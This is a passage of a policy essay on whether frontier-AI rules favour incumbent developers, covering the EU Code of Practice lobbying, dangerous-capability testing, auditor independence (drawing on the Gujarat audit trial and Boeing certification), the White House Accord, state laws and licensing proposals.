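The companies probably pressed for a change that the drafters were already considering. Their request matches the outcome and the dates fit, but they wrote that the chairs had raised the point as an open issue in the feedback form for the second draft, which means the drafters had doubts before the paper reached Berlin. There was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group CDT, criticised this strict reading, noting that the Act's recitals point to international approaches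 that do count bias and privacy. Members of the European Parliament protested that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

Microsoft next tried to remove harmful manipulation. In its April paper, it objected that this risk was "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". The same phrase had appeared in the joint paper two months earlier, about discrimination. Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy site, similarly argued that nobody could reasonably assess such a risk in a model by itself. The drafters had accepted this argument for discrimination but rejected it for manipulation, which is one of the four compulsory risks in the final text. This suggests that they were judging the risks separately rather than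 giving way to whoever had written in.

Non-discrimination also came back in a weaker form. In the final text, it is one of the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible systemic risks, but each company still decides whether to include it in its final list. For a risk outside the compulsory four, a company may use something other than capability tiers if tiers are unsuitable.

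Support for a shorter list extended beyond the largest firms to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, it argued that the compulsory risks were so speculative that they would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It considered only one of the four, cyber offence, reasonably concrete.

### Access and effort

An outside evaluator with black-box access can only type questions into a model and read its answers. With grey- or white-box access, the evaluator can also see some or all of the model's internal workings, which makes it easier to find abilities that the model does not readily show. In the second draft, signatories committed to "working towards" giving more evaluators grey- or white-box access, after weighing the risks to security.

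The developers called this a "red line" in their joint paper. They asked the drafters to restrict outsiders to an application programming interface (API), the remote connection ordinary business customers use, and to bar them from publishing their findings. Security is a serious concern because anyone who can inspect a model closely may be able to steal it. But the draft only encouraged the access that the companies said it required.

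The final text is firmer than the one they objected to. Evaluation teams, including outside ones, must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, and the Code gives a figure of 20 business days for most tests. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, though API access can be enough. It may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The developer can still dispute what is "appropriate", but the limit it preferred has been removed.

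Microsoft had more success on how much effort developers should put into eliciting capabilities. A performance indicator in the second draft called for developers to spend 75% as many engineering hours on eliciting the most serious capabilities as on their largest internal project unrelated to safety. For lower risks the figure was 33%. In February Microsoft objected that fixed percentages would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The third draft had no performance indicators, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version.

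Hours are indeed a crude measure, since a company that automated its testing would have looked negligent. The drafters had also called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments, so others may well have objected too. But the amount of elicitation effort can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, as in the seventh attempt described above. An outsider could have audited a 75% target, whereas experts will have to argue case by case about what counts as "state-of-the-art" elicitation, and most of the experts who know the model work for its developer.

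| What companies asked for | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Compulsory, with two exemptions | Failed |
| Limit outsiders to an API | Internal access "as appropriate" before release; an API may suffice afterwards | Mostly failed |
| Stop outside assessors publishing results | Evaluators may publish, normally after at most 30 business days | Failed |
| Take discrimination off the compulsory list | Removed, but kept as an example to consider | Succeeded |
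| Take harmful manipulation off it | Still compulsory | Failed |
| Drop fixed shares of engineering hours | Dropped, with all other indicators | Succeeded |
| Drop set qualifications for evaluation teams | "Indicative" only, and experience can replace a PhD | Partly succeeded |
| Abolish six-monthly reviews of the framework, or make them yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is cause | Partly succeeded |
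| Test only the model, not the products built on it | Tests must match the model's expected use, including its tools | Failed |

In its April paper, Microsoft also asked the drafters to drop reports of near misses. On this record, the companies got less of what they wanted on who tests and what outsiders may see than on how much work the developer must do. The table does not give a success rate, because it omits dozens of smaller requests in the papers, many about copyright.

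One change that suited developers was not among their recommendations on risk assessment. Under the second draft, companies were to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale comparable across signatories, following any guidance from the AI Office. The final rules on tiers contain no common scale, so two companies with equally capable hacking models can set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about risk while both complying. This change may matter more than anything in the table, but a search for matching letters would miss it.

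The companies' threats not to sign look weaker in hindsight. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are all on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and eventually accepted compulsory outside evaluation. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list and must show that it complies with the Act by other means.

### Which results the regulator sees

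A developer that runs a test several times can choose which result to report. In the example above, a single run at seven attempts had about a one-in-three chance of falling below the 50% line. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be accurate but would fall below the line about 70% of the time.

The joint paper's proposal would have allowed this. In the paper's section on documentation, the developers proposed replacing a description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out", arguing that the details might include trade secrets. Under the final Code, the report to the AI Office must contain all results relevant to understanding a systemic risk, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.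 The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection is a sensible precaution because a developer could otherwise pick five transcripts in which the model failed.

The developer still judges which results are relevant, and officials may not know about a run it left out. Developers can also control information through timing. In March 2025 Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Code signatories must complete their report before putting a model on the EU market.

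### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

American states let developers write much more of the test themselves. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe, in a safety framework, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the catastrophe, roughly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as expert help with a biological weapon. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how many attempts to allow or what score is too high.

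The law adds a requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The company therefore writes part of the legal trigger. New York took the same approach when it adopted California's text.

This rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises to add safeguards if its model solves half of 40 named hacking tasks within seven attempts. A second promises to add them if its experts conclude that the model provides "significant uplift" to attackers. A prosecutor could rerun the test to prove that the first company broke its promise. To prove that the second did, the prosecutor would have to show that its experts had not really reached the conclusion they wrote down. The company with the more specific promise takes on the greater legal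 risk, and its lawyers will presumably warn it of this before it publishes the next edition.

In California, a developer can also revise its framework without the state's approval, though it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore move the threshold first, provided it discloses the change. Publicity restrains companies somewhat, because journalists and rivals read these documents.

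Self-written frameworks also let a new company design tests that fit its model and budget. But incumbents wrote the first ones, and several states have since built laws around them, as some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had feared. The EU has also drawn on incumbents' frameworks. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft relied largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary promises.

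### Tests that governments run

A government could avoid many of these problems by testing models itself. The main American body for this is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It works on national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it has staff and contacts with access to classified knowledge that few companies have.

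CAISI inherited voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. A government tester in this position writes its own tasks and chooses the number of attempts, which removes two of the developer's main controls. But the company decides whether to take part, and the tester needs its cooperation to obtain early versions, models without safeguards, or any view of the internal workings. This dependence gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The agreements also attached no legal duty to any score, so the results could inform a release decision but not trigger one.

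Evaluators can test models with downloadable weights without the developer's permission. CAISI did so with several models from China's DeepSeek and published its evaluation in September 2025. When testing is voluntary, an open-weight challenger therefore cannot refuse scrutiny, while a closed incumbent can negotiate the terms. A legal right of access would make their positions more equal.

### The four questions for a capability test

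In the EU, independent drafters named the dangers that developers must consider, but each developer defines the tiers that determine whether its model has reached them. In California and New York, the legislature describes the catastrophe, and the developer writes nearly everything that connects that description to a test score. This gives incumbents more direct control over a definition than any other trigger considered so far, because they can write the threshold themselves instead of lobbying for a higher one.

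The company that develops a model usually also measures its dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators reduce the developer's control over that measurement under the EU Code, although their independence also depends on who selects and pays them. The most useful protection might be a rule that fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the treatment of repeated runs before anyone sees a score. Experts would disagree about the right settings, but every company would face the same ones.

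The exemptions favour companies that have already built models. A small firm may send the AI Office a less detailed report and ask for its help, but it has no earlier model to compare its first one with.

Companies also keep a say in later changes. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that the AI Office could encourage updates to the Code, but that signatories would still have to sign them. Each developer also revises its own framework, including the tiers. Under the final Code, it must record how and why it made each change and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Officials can then see whether a company raised a threshold shortly before a new model was due to reach it, and ask it to explain.

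## Does an outside auditor make the test independent?

A developer that tests its own models can choose the tasks, the number of attempts and, to some extent, the results it reports. Lawmakers who want to limit those choices often propose an outside auditor. But the developer normally hires and pays that auditor, and can replace it the next year. An auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks it to be.

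The company can also influence an audit by negotiating its scope. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor limited to black-box testing may miss abilities that the model's safeguards conceal. If the contract lets the company decide whether to publish, a bad report may never reach anyone who would act on it.

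Some invented figures show how strong the incentive to be lenient can be. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a client it expects to keep for five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client at once by 40 percentage points. Candour then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 × $1 million, or $2 million. For a purely selfish auditor, honesty pays only if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > $2 million.

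If a false report has a 2% chance of coming to light, exposure must cost the auditor more than $100 million. If the chance is 20%, the cost only has to exceed $10 million.

### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on whether a different arrangement helps comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the trial chose and paid a private firm to do it.

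Gujarat's audit safeguards were respectable on paper but didn't work. Audit teams needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Proposals for AI auditors often include much the same safeguards. Auditors and plant representatives in Gujarat told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so presumably some auditors had not taken them.

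All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions entered the trial. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
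- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers had the same agencies back-check a sample of those plants too, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. These back-checks did not affect the auditors' pay.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were probably less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

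Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, where the plant could no longer dismiss them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only random assignment could not count on an 80% improvement. In the invented example, random assignment would remove the $2 million cost of honest reporting, back-checks would raise the chance of exposure, and paying auditors for accuracy would make exposure more expensive. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay itself helped.

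### From chimneys to models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A typical AI audit has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat system but differs from it in other ways.

Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second tester, while a plant's emissions vary from week to week. But a capability score has no single true value, as a pollution reading does, because it depends on how the tester runs the test. The model in the earlier hacking example would be expected to score 34% with four attempts at each task and 52% with seven, so two honest auditors could disagree by 18 points. A back-check would expose dishonesty only if both auditors had to follow the same written protocol.

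AI auditors will also have far fewer clients. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients might lose a third of its income by offending one. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

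The most important difference may be whether a regulator can act on the audit. Plants in Gujarat presumably cut pollution because they expected accurate readings to reach a regulator that could close them or disconnect their water and electricity. Randomly assigning AI auditors might produce equally truthful reports, but a developer would have less reason to change its behaviour if no regulator could act on the reports.

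### Boeing's own certifiers

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator has that power but relies on the manufacturer's staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft, partly because it lacks the engineers to do it all. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, Boeing selected and paid the employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

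Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that Boeing's representatives had in several cases failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The report also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, so keeping the final decision inside government did not fully protect against the company's influence.

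The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the first crash. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. AI developers change their products far more often, and an auditor who doesn't hear about a late change may approve a different version from the one the developer releases.

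These inquiries cannot show what independent certifiers would have caught, so they are weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat trial. An outside AI auditor is also further removed from the developer than a Boeing engineer was from Boeing. The comparison is most useful on how certifiers are chosen. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA itself to approve each of the manufacturer's representatives and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

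### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

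The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It applies only to companies that sign it, so its trigger is about as easy for a company to control as a trigger can be. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list of signatories.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced several after officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

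| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee on compliance |

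The order of the deadlines favours the companies. Each may choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably check, so a company that knows its auditor's views can write standards it expects to pass. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. According to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, a weaker commitment than their promise to hire an auditor.

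The auditor reports to the board committee, which is better than reporting to management because an independent director has better reasons to welcome bad news than the manager whose model is about to launch. But the directors still have duties to the company.

Desai argues that the accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, an auditor's objectivity would be doubtful if it had helped design the controls it was checking. In the same month, a professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

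Both writers have a commercial interest in the question. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits and would presumably gain customers from a rule requiring accreditation. Stigler used occupational licences as an example of regulation that protects people already in a trade. Still, the warning about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where an audit could cost less than the measurements it was supposed to contain. Desai's list doesn't go far enough, because Gujarat already required qualifications and a fully accredited auditor can still fear losing a client.

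Under the accord, the six companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the document, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. If they do, legislators will start from audit practices that incumbents developed among themselves.

### The audit clause in three states

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed that requirement and raised the revenue a company needs before it counts as a large frontier developer. The amendments therefore reduced both the number of companies covered and what those companies had to do.

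The lobbying against early versions of the bill is consistent with industry influence on the audit clause, but no one can link a particular request to the deletion without the unreleased correspondence. A shortage of qualified auditors could also explain the deletion, but this explanation is weak because the duty was still five years away.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must have an audit each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

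| Arrangement | Outside audit | Who picks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promised, with hiring due by 31 December 2026 | The company |
| California SB 53 | Dropped before passage | Nobody, as there is no audit duty |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | Nobody, as there is no audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | The developer |
| Gujarat trial | Yearly | The researchers, at random |

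The EU's Code of Practice likewise leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators.

Illinois does address some of the other ways a company can influence an audit. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. These should make it harder for a company to withhold information from its auditor or hide an unwelcome finding.

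The audit's scope is more of a problem, because it covers compliance, and one of the act's main duties is to write and implement a safety framework. An auditor can verify that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that it promised the right ones. A vague framework is easier to comply with, so the audit may add to the existing incentive to write one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the act's independent verification with the self-reported compliance that other regulatory frameworks rely on. That is a fair description of the advance, but the auditor still checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote.

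The penalties are small for the largest firms. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For Alder, the invented incumbent with $40 billion in revenue, $3 million is less than 0.01% of a year's sales, and the embarrassment of a violation might cost it more than the fine.

OpenAI's support for state legislation is weak evidence about whether it wanted the audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the framework the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard. The audit is the main part of the Illinois law that is missing from the other two states' laws.

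A state could also regulate the auditors. AB 1405, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. It covered only audits required by state statute, so removing the audit requirement from SB 53 left it with one fewer kind of audit to cover. Enrolment would give the state a list from which it could assign an auditor to each developer, but enrolment alone would still let a developer choose whichever listed auditor it preferred.

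### Would private overseers compete to be strict?

Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by what they spend, also proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Joining would be voluntary. One of these bodies would check that a participating developer met a heightened standard of care, and the developer would get some protection from lawsuits in return. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

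California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, contained a version of this idea. The attorney general would designate the private bodies for three years at a time. The state could revoke a designation if the body lost its independence from the industry or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill.

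Ball objects to a single government regulator on grounds of practicality and "political economy". The case for the scheme as a defence against capture is that companies can weaken a centralised system by winning over one agency. If one of several overseers were captured, its work would look poor beside that of stricter competitors, and the government could withdraw its authorisation. Specialists at a private body might also earn enough to resist a job offer from a developer, which is harder on a civil servant's salary.

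The trouble is that a developer doesn't need to capture every overseer if it can choose one that is already lenient. Suppose each overseer has a 20% chance of being lenient, independently of the others. A single regulator would be lenient 20% of the time. With five overseers, the chance that at least one is lenient is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Competition could push the 20% higher, since a strict overseer that loses clients to a lenient one has to relax its standards or close. There are so few American firms at the frontier that losing two or three as clients would close a strict overseer.

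Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against one. Revocation is the most powerful tool in SB 813, because an overseer that lost its status would lose its whole business. It would work much better against frequent, visible failures than against rare catastrophes. A lenient overseer might collect fees for ten years before one of its clients' models caused serious harm, and revocation would come too late for the victims. The attorney general could act sooner by repeating a random sample of each overseer's tests, as the agencies in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

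American accounting offers a partial precedent. Since 2002 a private non-profit corporation has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and fined them, but companies still choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

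Governments could keep several private overseers and assign developers to them at random. In the example above, this would lower the chance of getting a lenient overseer from as much as 67% back to 20%. It would also remove most of the competition for clients that Ball considers an advantage. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer assigned to a strict overseer could stay out, unless it had to commit before the assignment.

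## Would a licence to develop or release models protect incumbents?

A licensing authority can stop a developer from training or selling a model by withholding permission, whereas an outside auditor can only report on the model. Critics think this power would end up protecting the companies that already hold licences, as Stigler thought occupational licences did.

### Registration, approval and certification

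People use the word "licence" for several arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what a developer may do if the government never replies.

| Arrangement | What the developer submits | If the government never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its name, or notice of a large training run | It goes ahead |
| Approval before training | A risk assessment and security plan | It cannot start training |
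| Approval before release | Test results for the finished model | It cannot sell the model |
| Certification of a product | Proof that one design meets set requirements | It cannot sell that design, but can go on selling older ones |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a notice requirement could grow into licensing. Governments would first ask for notice of large training runs. Later they might require approval for each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Eventually they might decide whether a tested model may be sold.

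The usual example of product certification is the FAA's type certificate. Boeing applies once for a design and then builds hundreds of aircraft to it. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, so a certification law would also have to specify how large a change requires a new certificate. If small changes require one, a company with a permanent licensing department will cope much better than a start-up.

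### How approval favours experienced companies

Requiring approval would help established developers even if they had no contact with officials. Suppose every applicant must spend $15 million on tests, documents and lawyers. Alder, the hypothetical incumbent with $40 billion in revenue, spends $375 million on a training run, so the application adds 4% to the cost. For Cedar, the start-up with $60 million in revenue and a $90 million training run, the application adds 17% and equals a quarter of its annual revenue.

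Waiting for a licence could cost Cedar more than applying for one. If a review takes six months and Cedar spends $8 million a month on salaries and rented chips, it needs another $48 million before it can sell its new model. By then the model will be half a year out of date. Alder faces the same wait but can keep selling the models it has already licensed.

Belfield, like one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, argues that compliance costs little compared with frontier training, which no start-up could afford anyway. This assumes that capable models will keep requiring ever larger training runs, and Belfield says the case for such rules would weaken if better algorithms changed that. A company like Cedar could exist because better algorithms let it match an older, more expensive model.

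A new agency will also tend to base its standards on what leading companies already do, since it has nothing else to copy. A newcomer with an unusual design then has to show that it meets requirements written with another company's product in mind.

### Faster review without favouritism

A regulator that knows an applicant well can reasonably decide sooner. Suppose it approves a model once it is at least 95% sure that the model is safe, which means odds of 19 to 1. It runs one test a month, and a safe model is twice as likely to pass each test as an unsafe one. After n passes, the odds that the model is safe are

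starting odds × 2^n.

Alder has a good record, so the regulator starts with odds of 4 to 1 for its model. The regulator knows nothing about Cedar, so it starts with odds of 1 to 1 for Cedar's. If both models pass every test, Alder's reaches 32 to 1 after three months and Cedar's after five. The regulator has held both companies to the same standard, but someone who saw only the approval dates might conclude that Alder had captured the regulator.

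*Protection Without Capture*, a 2004 article by Daniel Carpenter, models product approval, with drugs as the leading case. The regulator in the model learns about products and responds to political pressure, and it can produce the patterns that critics read as capture without being captured. This theoretical result offers an innocent explanation for quick approvals of established companies' drugs, but doesn't show that the explanation is true of any particular approval.

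Safety records would separate the two explanations better than review times do. In the example, approved models from either company have about a 3% chance of being unsafe. If officials favoured Alder by approving its models after two tests, that chance would rise to about 6% for Alder's models. But researchers would need roughly 750 approvals of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Drug regulators accumulate that many over decades. Kumar and Manning forecast far fewer frontier models by the end of 2028, so an AI licensing agency could favour incumbents for a long time before researchers could detect it from safety records.

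### The case for approval, and the case against

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme for licensing frontier models and begins with the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. The law that followed required evidence of safety before sale, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required evidence that drugs work. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already turned down the American application for thalidomide under the earlier law, so an approval agency can refuse a determined applicant even when its statute is weak.

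Under the proposed scheme, a developer planning a training run above a high compute threshold would apply for a training authorization, describing the model, its expected capabilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a card stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy the model.

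Requiring approval has one advantage against capture. *Certified Safe* argues that it narrows the gap between what companies know and what the government knows. Under most other triggers, a company that says little is left alone, whereas a company that needs approval has to make its case to get it. The company can still leave out an unfavourable result, but it can't simply decline to run the test.

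The scheme relies mainly on its threshold to protect small developers. *Certified Safe* expects few models to need approval, because dangerous capabilities require large investments, and recommends research into reducing the regulatory overhead for those that do. The threshold would protect most start-ups, but not Cedar, whose training run is large enough to be covered. Cedar is the kind of company an incumbent has most reason to worry about.

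The scheme is weakest where the applicant plans its own experiments, because the developer then again chooses the tasks, tools and number of attempts. *Certified Safe* bases the process on the FAA's and points out that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX, which happened abroad.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could make licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing work. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, says that a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before sale, and that these would take months or years to establish. At worst, the scheme would burden companies and researchers with fewer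 resources, impede useful safety research and leave market power with a handful of rich firms.

The brief adds that many of these concerns apply equally to registration, disclosure and auditing. This weakens the case against licensing in particular, since an annual audit also costs a small company proportionally more. But licensing also makes companies wait for approval before they can develop or release a model. The objection about feasibility is harder to answer. It also affects the risk of capture, because an agency that starts without its own tests will probably borrow the industry's.

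### From a licensing agency to the FRONTIER Act

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress in May 2023 for an AI licensing agency and independent audits (Axios, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, 2025). *Certified Safe* also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a supporter of approval regulation. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress did not enact it.

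In 2025 the same two senators proposed compulsory evaluation by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a developer that refused to take part, or broke the bill's ban on deployment, would pay at least $1 million a day. The test results would inform later standards and "licensing procedures". The article says the penalty would hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate, because Alder takes in about $110 million a day, though $1 million is six days' revenue for Cedar.

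A group of House members led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that large developers would register with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would license independent auditors to assess the very largest developers. No developer would need approval before releasing a model.

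The bill would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model based on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas a licence would require the developer to justify the release. This difference matters a great deal when there is little evidence, as is often the case with a new model.

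No US or EU law now requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The forum post *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets anyone block a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and a power to stop a model among the gaps in regulation.

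### Vetting without a licensing law

The American government began to decide when some models could be released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House drafted an executive order in response. A draft that Politico obtained gave the government 90 days to review such models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. President Trump postponed signing a version on 21 May, and the order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

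The postponement reportedly followed calls to the president from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A draft, a reported intervention and a weaker final text are more evidence of industry influence than is available for most triggers. But the calls were private, and nobody has published a request for the 30-day figure. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes Trump's own explanation, that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Industry probably influenced the decision to weaken the order, but not necessarily the choice of 30 days.

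The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives developers very little influence over the definition of a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

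Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents this as the first in a sequence of events. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

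The Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also calls it a preapproval regime, and says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from a new or existing statute. Export controls may have provided a way around the need for a new law, since the government already had the power to use them.

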